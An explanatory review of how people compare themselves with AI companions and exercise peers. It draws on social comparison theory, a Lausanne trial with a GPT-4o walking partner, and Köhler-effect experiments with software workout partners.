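# How people compare themselves with AI companions and with other people, and what this does to their wellbeing

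## What does it mean to compare yourself with an AI?

Social comparison means judging your own abilities, situation or relationships by comparing them with someone else's. Psychologists have studied it since the 1950s, nearly always between people, such as pupils in one classroom, colleagues in one office or friends looking at one another's holiday photographs. More recently, many people have also begun to spend time with AI companions, which are conversational AIs that their makers designed, or their users have adopted, as friends, partners or peers and not only as tools. Replika, launched in 2017, is sold for that purpose. Other people confide in a general assistant such as ChatGPT and get much the same companionship from it. Some programs also appear to join in activities. In a recent walking trial, for example, a simulated peer appeared to exercise alongside the user and reported activity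 figures that its designers had invented.

It isn't obvious that people would compare themselves, or their friends, with an AI companion. Older research on comparison between people gives reasons to expect either outcome.

### Why people look at other people

The social psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1954 that people have a drive to evaluate their opinions and abilities. He thought they had this drive because misjudging what they can do may have serious consequences. The encyclopedia entry *Social Comparison Processes* explains that, in Festinger's view, people try objective tests first and compare themselves with others when they have none. For example, someone can find out whether she can lift a suitcase by trying, but she depends largely on other people's opinions to judge whether her poems are any good.

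Festinger also discussed running. A stopwatch gives an exact time, but a runner who finishes five kilometres in 27 minutes learns little about her ability until she knows how fast other people run. So people may need to compare themselves with others to make sense of even a precise measurement.

Festinger argued that people compare themselves with others who are similar to them, because a comparison with someone far above or below them gives them little information. The biographical article *Leon Festinger* retells his examples of a chess novice who does not compare himself with recognised masters and a college student who does not measure his intellect against a toddler's. He also thought people are driven to keep improving their abilities, and Noba's textbook chapter *Social Comparison* quotes his phrase for this, "a unidirectional drive upward". Together the two ideas suggest that people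 will look for someone a little better than themselves. *Teachers' Use of Within-Class Ability Groups in the Primary Classroom* reviews research in which secondary-school pupils did choose comparison targets who slightly outperformed them.

### Contrast, assimilation and closeness

Comparison is upward when the other person seems better off and downward when they seem worse off. Either kind can make people feel better or worse, depending on whether it leads to contrast or assimilation. Contrast makes people see themselves as less like the other person, so they feel worse after an upward comparison and better after a downward one. Assimilation makes them see themselves as more like the other person, so a stronger runner makes them feel that they could be fast too.

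*Envy, Social Comparison, and Depression on Social Networking Sites* (Carraturo, Di Perna and colleagues, 2023) describes how the psychologist Richard Smith sorted the emotions of comparison along these lines.

| | Contrast | Assimilation |
|---|---|---|
| Upward comparison | envy, shame, bitterness | admiration, optimism, inspiration |
| Downward comparison | pride, contempt, pleasure at another's misfortune | worry, pity, sympathy |

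According to Smith, a person's reaction depends on how much control they think they have over the gap. People who believe they can catch up feel inspired, while those who believe they can't feel envious. Thomas Mussweiler, another psychologist, emphasised a quick judgement of similarity. People form a hunch that they are like or unlike the target, then search their memory for facts about themselves that fit the hunch, and those facts shift their self-image toward or away from the target.

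In practice, contrast is much stronger than assimilation. *A social comparison theory meta-analysis 60+ years on* (Gerber, Wheeler and Suls, 2018) pooled more than six decades of experiments. When people could choose between a better and a worse target, and nothing had threatened their self-image, they strongly preferred to compare themselves with the better one. Afterwards, they mostly felt worse about themselves. In experiments that manipulated where participants stood, the effect on their estimates of their own ability was between −0.65 and −0.75, which is large by the standards of the field. Prompting participants to think about similarities produced only very weak assimilation.

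One objection is that ordinary surveys hide the good kind of comparison. According to *The Development and Validation of Measurement Scales of Upward State Social Comparison*, most research on social media has not separated people who look at someone better off and think "I could be like that" from people who think "I'm nothing like that". This may well explain why surveys so often find only harm. It does less to explain Gerber and colleagues' result, since their analysis included experiments that tried to produce the first reaction, called assimilation, and barely managed it.

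Abraham Tesser's self-evaluation maintenance model adds closeness as a factor in social comparison. It starts from the idea that people want to keep a good opinion of themselves. *Some affective consequences of social comparison and reflection processes* (Tesser and Millar, 1988) gives the model's main claim, that when someone outperforms us on a task that matters to our sense of who we are, a closer relationship makes the threat greater. A keen amateur cellist can enjoy listening to a famous soloist and still feel a pang when her sister wins a conservatoire place. If she had no interest in the cello herself, her sister's success would reflect well on her, and their closeness would add to the pleasure.

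Most of the evidence on closeness supports Tesser. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Social Media Exposure to Upward Comparison* (McComb, Vanman and Tobin, 2023) reports that, in the experiments Gerber and colleagues pooled, upward comparison had a stronger effect when the target was a close connection. But one study that Carraturo and colleagues reviewed found that upward comparison with a close friend was more strongly associated with inspiration and similar feelings (a standardised coefficient of 0.46) than with envy and similar feelings (0.28). The researchers suspected that participants, who came from a culture that prizes social harmony, felt obliged to say they were glad about a friend's success.

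### What comparison with people does to wellbeing

Most of the recent evidence comes from social media, where people compare themselves with others unusually often. In studies that McComb and colleagues cite, Facebook users made about three comparisons in twenty minutes, while people made about one a day in ordinary life.

*"Looking up" linked to feeling down* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combined 54 samples with a total of 36,583 participants. The average correlation between upward comparison on social media and poorer psychological functioning was 0.33, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This means that differences in upward comparison account for about 11% of the differences in psychological functioning. The link was strongest, at 0.44, for envy, body dissatisfaction, loneliness and fear of negative evaluation taken together. It was 0.38 for anxiety, 0.31 for depression,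 0.27 for lower wellbeing (life satisfaction, happiness and good mood) and 0.26 for lower self-esteem.

These are raw correlations. The researchers left out studies that reported only figures adjusted for other influences, and many of the samples were students or other easily recruited volunteers. Unhappiness may also lead people to compare themselves more. Carraturo and colleagues found only nine studies that covered comparison, envy and depression together, and only two could test which came first. In both, depression came before envy and comparison. One followed Facebook users over time and found that depression predicted later envy, but not the reverse.

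Experiments avoid this problem by assigning what each participant sees. McComb and colleagues pooled 48 articles with 7,679 participants and found that people who saw others superior to them on social media did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than people who saw others inferior to them or neutral material (g = −0.24). Roughly six in ten people in the other groups did better than the average person who saw superior people. The effect was larger for body image (−0.31) than for self-esteem (−0.21), mental health (−0.21) or subjective wellbeing (−0.19). The harm is therefore modest, at least over the short span of an experiment. Most of the studies used attractive or idealised images, so they are a better guide to how people feel about their looks than to how they feel about being outperformed. McComb and colleagues also did not check how much participants compared themselves with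 others, but inferred it from what the participants saw.

People differ in how strongly comparison affects their mood, and that may matter more than how often they encounter it. Irmer and Schmiedek (2026), in *Affective reactivity to upward social comparisons rather than social media use*, followed 200 children aged 10 to 14 in Germany. Every evening for two weeks, the children rated their mood, their use of Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, and statements such as that others "have a better life than me". They also filled in a depression questionnaire before and after the two weeks. The children whose mood fell most on days when others seemed better off had worse average mood over the fortnight, and worse average mood predicted a rise in depressive symptoms. The estimate for this path, from mood reactivity through average mood to depressive symptoms, was 0.18, with a plausible range of 0.08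 to 0.34.

By contrast, neither the amount of social media use nor the strength of a child's mood reaction to it predicted average mood or depressive symptoms. Irmer and Schmiedek caution that they measured mood reactions and average mood in the same two weeks, so the causal order is unclear, and that two weeks is a short time for depression to change. Their sample also leaned towards well-off, educated families. Still, the distinction between exposure and evaluation is useful for thinking about AI. If it holds there too, the number of hours someone spends with a companion app will be a poor indicator of whether they are comparing themselves with it.

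### Why an AI is an odd target

Festinger wrote about comparison with other people, and an AI fits his account badly. It has no body, so when a simulated exercising peer reports a six-kilometre run, no one has run it. It doesn't tire, get bored or have a bad week unless its designers script one. A runner can learn from a human rival's result what a body something like hers can do with effort, but she can't learn this from an AI's result, because a designer chose the number.

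An AI may be too different from its users for the comparison to be informative, as a chess master is for a novice. But designers can tune an AI to any level. They can keep it slightly ahead of each user every day, which is where people prefer a comparison target to be, and no human training partner could do that for long. They can also give it the user's age, job and bad knee. An AI can therefore closely match a person's results while reaching them in a completely different way, and the classic theory doesn't settle which kind of similarity matters. If Mussweiler is right that a quick impression of similarity shapes how people respond to a comparison, a convincing persona might be enough. Even then, Gerber and colleagues found only weak assimilation, which is a reason to doubt that a friendly AI slightly ahead of its user will reliably inspire anyone.

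Researchers have begun to extend the theory anyway. *Comparing Human Ability with Generative AI* (2026), a paper about journalism and communication students, treats AI as an external standard that people use to judge their abilities and whether they need to improve. Smith's point about control may not fit this kind of comparison. A student who sees an AI write a clean news story in four seconds can't hope to match its speed. On his scheme, this should lead to envy or shame, but she might equally not mind, just as most people don't mind that a calculator is better than them at long division.

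### Two rival predictions

Whether someone shrugs off a comparison with an AI depends on whether people respond to machines socially, a question researchers disagreed about before chatbots existed. In the 1990s Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University, and his colleagues argued that people apply social rules to machines out of habit. In one of their experiments, participants who rated a computer's performance on that same computer gave kinder ratings than those who used a different one, as if to spare its feelings, though hardly anyone believes a desktop computer has any. If the habit is that strong, an AI that chats, encourages and posts its scores should prompt ordinary social comparison, with the hurt and motivation that come with it, even in users who know exactly what it is.

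The opposing view is that people respond less once they know that nobody is there. Jim Blascovich, a psychologist who worked with virtual reality, argued that a figure on a screen influences people more when they believe a person is controlling it, and that a software-controlled figure has to behave very realistically to have the same influence. On this view, being outperformed by an AI should hurt less, and an AI peer should motivate less, because both effects depend on there being someone to fall behind.

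To test whether comparing yourself with an AI differs from comparing yourself with a person, an experimenter can show everyone the same performance, tell half of them that a person produced it and half that an AI did, and look for a difference in how they feel or how hard they try. Several teams have run experiments in which people lose to an AI. Real use is less clear-cut than the laboratory, because a fluent companion can create social presence, the feeling that someone is really there, even in a user who would say, if asked, that no one is.

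### Three comparisons that are easy to mix up

In research on AI companions, "comparison" means three different things, and a finding about one is often presented as a finding about another.

In a performance comparison, a user measures their own results or effort against an AI's. For example, a woman who has walked 4,000 steps sees in her fitness app that her AI walking partner "did" 5,000, and goes out again after dinner. Nearly all the theory above concerns comparisons of this kind, because people are judging themselves. *Inspired or entitled?* (2026) examines a related case, in which a colleague's work improves because she uses AI. We don't count that as a performance comparison here because the target is still a person.

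In a relationship comparison, a user measures friends, family or partners against an AI companion. For example, a man whose companion answers within seconds at midnight and remembers his dog's name notices that his brother takes two days to reply. Festinger's theory doesn't cover this directly, since the man is judging his brother and not himself, but the idea of contrast still applies because the brother may look worse next to the companion.

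Researchers make the remaining kind of comparison, which is between groups of people. For example, a team might assign 100 people to talk to a chatbot every evening for a month and another 100 to talk to a stranger, then check which group is less lonely. The participants don't have to compare themselves or their friends with anything. If both groups ended up equally lonely, that wouldn't show whether the chatbot users now find their friends slow and forgetful.

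The disagreement between Nass and Blascovich also applies differently to these cases. Knowing that no one walked the 5,000 steps may well take away their effect. But the man with the slow brother really does get quick replies, whatever he believes about what sends them.

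## Do people treat an AI peer's simulated effort as real competition?

Alessandro Silacci and his colleagues at the University of Lausanne built the simulated exercising peer from the walking trial, and students used it for three months. An AI fitness coach gives advice and encouragement, while a simulated peer also gives users someone else's progress to compare with their own.

Many people exercise more when they have company, but human partners fall ill, lose interest or turn out to be far fitter. A simulated peer avoids these problems, but it can only work as a rival if users treat its invented exercise figures as something like real results.

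### What people expect from an AI teammate

Silacci, Caon and Cherubini (2025), in *When motivation can be more than a message*, interviewed 12 people (average age 23) who had taken part in a six-month step competition at a university. Teams competed every week, and an app showed everyone's step counts on leaderboards. The interviewees talked first about their human teammates and then about how they would feel if some teammates were AI agents.

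Many interviewees had compared themselves with the strongest walkers and tried to match them. When they fell too far behind, some hid the app or stopped looking at the leaderboard. They also checked whether other players' step counts were believable. When a number looked odd, they searched the player's profile, which listed age, hobbies and favourite sports, for an explanation. One person decided that a teammate with 20,000 steps a day must be a runner. When people found no explanation, they grew suspicious, and one wondered whether a teammate "may have been a computer".

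Most interviewees had a low opinion of AI teammates before anyone offered them one. One said that "the competition is between the people". Another said that a program's step count would be "a number that is useless", because it involved no physical effort. But several could imagine using an agent as a daily target, and one called it "a motor for motivation". Others proposed copying the steps of a real person, such as an athlete, so that the number would represent steps someone had taken.

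These answers distinguish between using another walker's step count as a target and treating that walker as a rival. A target can be any number at a useful level, such as 10,000 steps a day, and nobody feels beaten by it. Rivalry requires someone who could have walked less but didn't. If people use an AI peer only as a target, its effect should resemble that of setting a goal, and the psychology of envy and inspiration may hardly apply.

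The pilot can't show how people behave with a real AI peer, because none of the interviewees had used one. They had also just spent months with anonymous teammates whose figures they sometimes doubted. Nine of the 12 had walked less than the competition's median of about 31,000 steps a week, so the group may have been unusually negative about leaderboards. Based on their comments, Silacci and colleagues suggested that designers make an agent slow down or look tired after a long day, keep its figures within human reach, and adjust its pace to the user's.

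### Why a partner's effort might matter

Experiments on cooperation give some reason to take the interviewees seriously. In *Investing in Commitment*, Székely and Michael (2018) had people play a version of the computer game Snake, in which a snake moves around the screen eating apples. The participant steered left and right while a partner steered up and down. Apples appeared more and more slowly, which made each round duller, and the participant could end the round at any time. Before each round, the partner had to unlock the game by typing out a distorted string of letters, like the ones websites use to keep out bots. On some rounds the string had three characters and took four seconds, and on others it had 12 and took 16 seconds.

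The partner was always software, and its puzzle-solving was a prepared video. In one experiment, 26 participants met a person in the waiting area and believed this was their partner. They kept playing for about 86 seconds after a hard puzzle and 78 seconds after an easy one, a medium-sized effect (d = 0.475). In another, 26 participants knew their partner was an algorithm. They played for 99 seconds after a hard puzzle and 98 seconds after an easy one, so the apparent effort made no detectable difference (d = 0.10).

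If anything, people played longer with the algorithm than with a human partner, though the two experiments used different participants. But seeing the partner work hard made people persist longer only when the partner was human. Székely and Michael think a partner's effort makes the other player feel committed, because it suggests that the partner cares about the task and would be disappointed if the other player stopped. Their explanation wouldn't apply to an algorithm, which can't be disappointed.

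Chennells and Michael (2018), in *Effort and performance in a cooperative activity*, found a similar effect on physical effort. Their 27 participants earned points to share with a partner by repeatedly pressing a key to move a cursor along a bar, and the task became harder as they went. When the partner seemed to have worked hard beforehand, participants pressed more, kept going longer and earned more points, by 12% to 18%. This partner was also software that participants took for a person.

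But a machine's apparent effort can also affect how long people persist. In *The Perception of a Robot Partner's Effort Elicits a Sense of Commitment*, by Székely, Powell and colleagues, participants played the Snake game believing that their partner was the iCub, a child-like humanoid robot in Genoa. They first watched videos of the robot practising the game and the puzzles. They then persisted for about 84 seconds when the robot had supposedly worked hard, against 74 when it had not (d = 0.54). The effect was as large as with a supposed human partner.

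The robot's effort was therefore believable enough to matter, perhaps because people had watched its fingers press the keys or because they thought of a humanoid robot as more like a person. Each experiment had only 26 participants, and the comparison between algorithm, robot and human spans separate experiments, so the exact differences are uncertain. The experiments also concern helping a partner rather than trying to beat one. Still, they suggest that the pilot's interviewees were right to ask whether there was any effort behind the number, and that a visible body might change the answer.

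Virtual reality research provides a further hint of this. *Virtual workout partners may not be real but they still feel real* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a study in which exercising beside prerecorded avatars gave people a sense of company and tended to increase their physical activity.

### Building a peer that is slightly ahead

The Lausanne group developed its own simulated peer from a small design study in October 2021, described in *Navigating the design of simulated exercising peers* (Silacci, Cherubini and Caon, 2025). Sixteen students walked beside Lake Geneva for 45 minutes, using a step-counting app with a leaderboard. Each group had an extra member called Eduardo, whose profile picture showed a person with an "AI" label. Eduardo started with no steps, slowly caught up, and overtook everyone in the last 15 minutes. Afterwards, the researchers explained how Eduardo worked.

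The students then designed their own simulated peers. Three of the four groups had found it eerie to compete against a human-looking picture they knew was an AI, so they chose animals or a cyborg instead. The fourth group wanted a human figure with the body they hoped to achieve. Several students thought the peer should adapt to its user. One imagined a peer that stayed slightly behind on most days and pulled ahead on others, because a user who always won would lose interest.

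That proposal matches an idea from self-determination theory, an account of motivation that the group used throughout its work. The theory holds that people need to feel autonomous, competent and connected to others, and that an "optimal challenge", neither too easy nor too hard, helps them feel competent. Festinger expected people to look for comparison targets at roughly the same level.

Silacci, Cherubini and colleagues (2026) tested such a peer over a longer period in *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual*, a six-month randomised trial with 280 students who were already at least moderately active and ready to do more. One group exercised alone, and members of another each had a fellow participant as a partner. The rest walked with an AI called Alex, which appeared to some as a human in a hoodie with an AI logo and to others as a cyborg with robotic features.

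Everyone received the same goal of 70,000 steps a week, or 10,000 a day, and their iPhones counted the steps. After two weeks of setup, the partners were available for three months, from 28 October 2024 to 28 January 2025. The researchers then switched off the social features and kept counting steps for another three months. Students with a partner could send messages and see the partner's progress towards the daily goal, but not the partner's exact step count.

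GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, generated Alex's messages and step counts. Every hour, the system gave the model the student's steps for the previous hour and their total for the same day a week earlier, and instructed it to produce a number that would challenge the student without discouraging them. For example, if a student had walked 600 steps between nine and ten on a Tuesday, and 8,000 in total the Tuesday before, the model might have credited Alex with 700 steps for that hour. No formula set the margin, so GPT-4o chose it each time.

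The model based Alex's steps on the student's own recent record, with something added or taken away. So if a student walked less for a few weeks, Alex might have slowed down too.

Silacci and colleagues told students at the outset that Alex was an AI, and Alex always presented itself as one. The trial therefore tests how invented effort affects people who know it is invented. In the Snake experiments, an algorithm's effort stopped mattering when people knew it was invented.

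### What the students made of Alex's steps

After the three months with partners, Silacci and colleagues interviewed 30 students, choosing people with a range of questionnaire answers. Some of those who had walked with Alex enjoyed the contest. One liked the idea of competing with a chatbot because it kept them involved. Another used Alex's progress as a target, a performance comparison that, by the student's own account, led them to go for a walk on days when Alex was ahead.

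Others couldn't take the comparison seriously. One student said it was strange to compete with something that doesn't literally walk or run. They thought daily reports of Alex's steps might still produce a feeling of competition, "but deep down there's nothing behind it". Another called the figures arbitrary, because "there isn't a person walking in front of me". A third objected to the goal itself, since they thought neither 10,000 steps nor beating Alex was a worthwhile aim, and that a walk should lead somewhere beautiful.

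The student who half felt the competition while denying that there was any seems to partly support both Nass and Blascovich. The student seems to have responded socially out of habit, as Nass would predict, but knowing what Alex was seems to have weakened that response, as Blascovich would predict.

Reactions to human partners were mixed. One student was motivated to catch up with a partner but had too many other commitments. Another got "a small personal satisfaction" from winning. But one said the partner's progress didn't matter, and another had a partner who walked so little that there seemed to be nothing to compete with, which apparently made that person as poor a rival as an AI.

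Silacci and colleagues conclude that the AI peers "did not function as credible comparison partners" and that their strength lay in steady encouragement. The interviews support the idea that most people found Alex's effort hard to believe in. They don't show how common each reaction was, because the researchers picked interviewees for variety and didn't report how many felt each way. Students who found the whole idea silly may also have left the trial before they could be interviewed.

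Many students cared more about how Alex behaved in conversation than about whether it looked human. They noticed repetitive messages and too many exclamation marks. One complained that it kept urging them to walk when they couldn't, and another that its reminders came at stressful times. But students could welcome a sympathetic reply when they explained that they hadn't had time to walk. They rarely described Alex as a competitor in these passages. They talked about it more like a coach or an assistant, roles that Silacci and colleagues say many of them gave it.

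### Did anyone walk more?

Participants' phones recorded their steps, so we can compare what they did with what they said about their motivation. The table below gives the results as levels, calculated by adding up the coefficients that Silacci and colleagues published. Zero is the control group's average before the partners arrived. The figures are almost certainly in standard deviations of weekly steps, although they are labelled as unstandardised, because a difference of 0.28 steps a week would be meaningless.

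| Weekly steps | Alone | Human partner | Alex as human | Alex as cyborg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trial period | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.07 | −0.12 |
| Three months with partners | −0.11 | −0.05 | −0.14 | −0.33 |
| Three months afterwards | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Change from before to during | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.21 | −0.21 |

Every group walked less after the partners were introduced, which is unsurprising given that this period covered early winter, the holidays and exams. But walking fell by 0.10 of a standard deviation more in each of the two groups with Alex than in the control group, which had no partner. Both differences were statistically significant (p ≤ .001). Among students with a human partner, walking fell by 0.04 of a standard deviation more than in the control group, which was not significant (p = .135).

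The researchers had predicted that students with any kind of partner would increase their steps more than students walking alone. They list this prediction as "partially supported", citing the statistically significant differences between the AI groups and the control group. But those differences run in the opposite direction from the prediction. On these figures, steps fell slightly more among students who walked with Alex than among those who walked alone.

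They also predicted that steps would decline least in the AI and control groups in the months after the partners disappeared, and they again report partial support. But steps rose in every group between the two periods, as winter turned to spring. Steps rose least in the group with the human-looking Alex, by 0.23 compared with 0.33 in the control group, and that group ended barely above where it had started.

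The one positive headline result on steps is that students with a human partner walked more than students with the cyborg, by 0.28 during the three months (p = .032) and 0.30 afterwards (p = .019). This is weak evidence that a human partner motivates people better, because the human-partner group was already 0.22 ahead before anyone had a partner, so the gap grew by only about 0.06 during the trial. That took it from just below the threshold for statistical significance to just above it, which requires only a small change.

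These differences are small in practice. The students averaged about 7,100 steps a day, with a standard deviation of about 5,800. A gap of 0.06 standard deviations is therefore fewer than 350 steps a day. The AI groups trailed the control group by 0.10 standard deviations, which is fewer than 600 steps a day, or a few minutes' walk.

The trial does not show that Alex put people off walking. As Silacci and colleagues describe it, the analysis allowed for students starting at different levels, but not for winter and exams changing some students' habits more than others'. Leaving that out usually makes differences in change between groups look more certain than they are. Alex's steps came from the student's own record, so Alex may also have made a bad month feel normal. This is a guess, because the trial had no version of Alex with fixed steps.

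Of the 280 students, 252 finished setup and 250 supplied at least some step data, but only 128 kept synchronising their phones for all six months, an attrition rate of 54%. Some students left because of exams or app faults, and others left after collecting the first part of their payment. The published step analysis covers those 128, or about 32 in each group if the losses were even.

Random assignment makes groups alike at the start, but if different sorts of people then leave each group, comparing those who remain can mislead in either direction. If students who disliked Alex's reminders during exams deleted the app, the students left in the AI groups would be the ones who got on with it, and their results would look better than the average student's. If busy students left because the app had already helped them form a habit, the bias would run the other way. Analysing everyone who had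 supplied data would have reduced this problem, and the type of model the researchers used can handle missing days.

The trial was also too small to detect the expected effects reliably. Before it started, Silacci and colleagues calculated a statistical power of .62, assuming all 280 students took part and the effect was medium to large. Even if such an effect existed, they would have had a 38% chance of missing it, and with 128 students the chance was higher. They rightly warn that non-significant results need caution, but they also suggest that the significant ones are probably robust. Low power is a problem for those too, because a significant difference found in a small study tends to be an overestimate.

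Four of the trial's five researchers have since described its outcome more plainly in a review of 13 studies, *Large language models for promoting physical activity* (Silacci, Boldi and colleagues, 2026). They report that the trial produced no overall increase in physical activity over the control group and call the behavioural result "largely null", which is a much better summary than "partially supported".

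Other AI exercise programs have not done clearly better, although they act as coaches rather than peers. Only three of the 13 studies in the review measured physical activity objectively, and one of those was the Lausanne trial. In the second, 66 adults used a humorous chatbot, a plain chatbot or neither, and only the humorous one increased their steps. The third, from Stanford University, tested an exercise app called Bloom with and without a language-model coach. Both groups became more active, but the coach gave no clear extra benefit.

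The Stanford study suggests that an AI can change how people think about exercise even when activity doesn't differ between groups. According to Stanford (2026), Bloom's users came to see activity as more achievable and beneficial. Silacci and colleagues add that these users also used the app much more than people without the AI coach. Studies in this field commonly find that users like the program, open it often and say that it helps, but that step counts differ little or not at all between groups.

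### Feeling that someone is there, and feeling supported

The strongest results of the Lausanne trial concern how students felt about their partners. At the end of each of the three months, students rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One set measured social presence, using a scale from research on trust in online shopping with items such as "There is a sense of sociability with Alex, the chatbot". Another measured the working alliance, a psychotherapy term for the cooperation between therapist and client.

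Silacci and colleagues used only the personal bond part of the working alliance questionnaire, with items such as "I feel that Alex appreciates me", and left out the parts on agreement about goals and tasks. A high score means that students felt liked and appreciated. Silacci and colleagues later describe the AI as good at "task-focused collaboration", which these items don't measure.

Students with human partners gave social presence scores about one point higher than students with Alex. But they rated their bond with their partner at about 2.5 to 2.7, while students with either version of Alex rated it at about 4.0 to 4.5. Silacci and colleagues call this the "partnership paradox", since people feel a stronger sense that someone is there when their partner is human but feel more supported by an AI.

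The evidence is stronger for the difference in the bond than for the difference in social presence. The difference in the bond was very clear (p < .001), and the type of partner accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation in scores, compared with about 6% for social presence. The paper also reports the p-value for the overall test of social presence as .059 in the text, which misses the usual threshold of .05, but as .018 in the tables, which passes it. The published test statistic corresponds to about .018, so the error is probably in the text. Based on the test statistics, only about 94 students contributed to the social presence result.

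A bond score of 4.0 to 4.5 is at or just above the midpoint of the seven-point scale, so students on average were neutral or agreed very slightly that Alex appreciated them. Alex looks good by comparison because students clearly disagreed with the same statements about their human partners.

They may have done so because many of the human partners barely talked to each other. One student never exchanged a word with their partner because neither made the first move, which would make it hard to feel appreciated. Another wasn't looking for conversation. A student who did make an effort got short replies and felt rejected. Alex answered every message, and wrote at one in the afternoon whenever there had been no contact for 24 hours. Silacci and colleagues also point out that language models learn in training to be warm and agreeable.

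The trial compared a program that had to write every day with a person who didn't have to write at all. Silacci and colleagues argue that Alex's constant availability is an advantage of AI, not a flaw in the method. This is a reasonable answer for someone designing a fitness app, because an app that pairs strangers will produce many silent pairs. But the trial doesn't show that people form better bonds with an AI than with other people. Testing that would have required reminding the human partners to write every day, or having students bring a friend.

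Even though many human partners hardly wrote, students felt more socially connected to them than to Alex, a program that sent friendly messages every day. Knowing that the partner was another student in Lausanne, whether or not they walked, seems to have created a connection that Alex's messages couldn't. But the interviews suggest that this feeling depended on the partner responding now and then, and that with a completely silent partner, it could feel as if no one was there.

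The questionnaire on how close or distant people feel (relatedness) showed no significant difference between groups (p = .091), although the researchers had expected Alex to do better than a human partner. Alex's two appearances did not differ significantly in relatedness (p = 1.000) or bond scores, so the trial showed no sign of the eerie feelings from the lakeside walk. The relatedness scores are hard to interpret, though, because the statistics imply that the students who walked alone also answered, and they had no partner to feel close to.

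If students had really grown attached to Alex, one would expect that to show in relatedness as well as in the bond. It did not show in relatedness, which fits what several students said. One described a supportive relationship aimed at taking more steps "but nothing more". Another said that Alex was neither a friend nor someone close, and that its kind words had not increased the student's motivation. People can apparently agree that a program treats them kindly without feeling close to it. However, a few students with the cyborg did report growing closer to it and even asked it for advice.

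Perceived competence, meaning how good students thought they were at the activity, rose slightly over the three months but did not differ significantly between groups (p = .207). This was the trial's closest measure of how comparing performance affects students. It gave no sign that Alex's invented progress damaged students' confidence, or that it built confidence better than a human partner or no partner did. However, with roughly 30 students in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest change in confidence. It also did not measure loneliness, mood, life satisfaction or symptoms of mental illness.

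## Do people try harder alongside or against a person than a machine?

In the Lausanne walking trial, students with an AI peer walked no more than students without one, but weekly steps are only a rough measure of effort. Laboratory experiments measure effort more directly by timing how long someone holds an exercise or counting how much of a dull task they finish. A few also vary whether people believe their partner or rival is human.

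Partners and rivals need separate treatment. A strong partner helps someone reach a shared result, while a strong rival may cost them a prize.

### The weakest member of the team

People often work harder in a team than alone when they are its weakest member and the result depends on them. Psychologists call this the Köhler effect, after the German psychologist Otto Köhler. For example, if two hikers have to arrive together, the slower one sets the pace, and she will often walk faster than she would alone.

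*Cyber Buddy is Better than No Buddy* (Feltz, Forlenza and colleagues, 2014) attributes the weaker person's extra effort to two processes. She compares herself unfavourably with her partner and tries to close the gap. She also knows that her effort is indispensable because the team can't do better than she does. The effect is strongest when the weakest member's performance sets the team's score.

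Deborah Feltz, a sport psychologist at Michigan State University, had already built the effect into exercise games. In earlier experiments, a stronger partner on screen led people to hold planks 24% longer and cycle 125% longer. Those partners were recordings, but participants believed they were watching live video. A software partner would make that deception unnecessary, but Feltz and her colleagues didn't know whether people would compare themselves with software or mind letting it down.

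The researchers had 120 students do five abdominal planks alone, holding each for as long as they could, and then repeat all five after a rest. In the second round, a quarter of the students exercised alone again. The others met a partner through what looked like a webcam link and swapped names, home towns and hobbies. One group believed that their partner was a person in another laboratory, although the video was a recording. Another group saw the same recording through a filter that made it look like a cartoon. A third group saw an animated character with speech bubbles and no facial expression. The researchers told the last two groups that their partner was computer-generated.

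Researchers told each student with a partner that the partner had held the planks 40% longer than the student had, and that the team's score would be the time of whoever stopped first. The partner then outlasted the student on every exercise. The table gives the results in seconds, added up over the five planks.

| Partner in the second round | Change from first round | Gain over exercising alone | Same gain, adjusted for first-round times |
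|---|---|---|---|
| None | −47 | | |
| Believed human | +33 | 80 | 74 |
| Software, nearly human | −10 | 37 | 29 |
| Software, hardly human | −18 | 29 | 19 |

Students held the planks for a total of about 290 seconds in the first round. Those who exercised alone held them for 47 seconds less in the second, probably because they were tired or bored. All three kinds of partner reduced or reversed that loss, but the gain from software was less than half the gain from a supposed human. In Healio's *Virtual buddy improved exercise performance* (2014), Feltz put the software gain at 33 seconds, the average of the two software groups. Over five planks, that is about seven extra seconds per plank, compared with about 16 for a supposed human partner.

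The filter condition is the most informative because it showed the same body doing the same exercises as the unfiltered video, and students rated it nearly as human (3.31 against 3.86, not a statistically significant difference). Yet students who knew it was software gained 37 seconds instead of 80. The two software partners looked very different, but the gains with them differed by only nine seconds, which could easily be chance. So what students believed about the partner seems to have mattered more than how it looked, as Blascovich would predict. Nass was partly right too, since students tried harder with a partner they knew was artificial than with no partner. The evidence for this is weaker for the animated character, whose advantage over no partner was not significant after adjustment (p = .13).

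Feltz and colleagues also told the software groups that their partner would tire "just like a real person". The partner was actually a looped video or a still image, which could have outlasted anyone. Students who knew this might have thought it pointless to try to keep up, and a commercial product would presumably have to tell its users that the partner doesn't tire.

### Software partners over days and months

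Some later experiments found the same gain. Samendinger, Forlenza and Winn (2017), in *Introductory dialogue and the Köhler Effect in software-generated workout partners*, found that adults with an average age of 39 lasted about 29 seconds longer at abdominal exercises with a stronger software partner than alone (d = 0.62 and 0.76 for two versions of the partner). One version held a conversation in which users chose their replies, and the other followed a fixed script, but this made no significant difference. Moss, Feltz and colleagues (2018), in *Intergroup Competition in Exergames*, also found that 90 young adults worked harder with a software partner than alone, whether or not their team faced a rival team.

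Each of those gains came from a single type of exercise over a short period. Results are less impressive for exercise that people repeat. In *Group dynamics motivation to increase exercise intensity with a virtual partner* (Samendinger, Hill and colleagues, 2019), 85 active middle-aged adults rode a stationary bike for six days. Some rode alone, some rode with a stronger software partner that was not on their team, and some rode with that partner as a team-mate whose score depended on theirs. Every group improved, and no group improved significantly more than another.

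Outside the laboratory, Samendinger, Pfeiffer and Feltz (2018), in *Testing group dynamics with a virtual partner to increase physical activity motivation*, gave adults a phone app to walk with wherever they liked for three weeks. People whose partner walked in step with them during the warm-up walked for longer than people without a partner, by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.47). This gain is similar to those in the laboratory and would be useful if real, but it was not statistically significant and, in a small sample, could be due to chance. The Lausanne trial, which was larger and longer, suggests it was chance, though its peer was a companion to keep up with, not a team-mate whose score depended on the user's.

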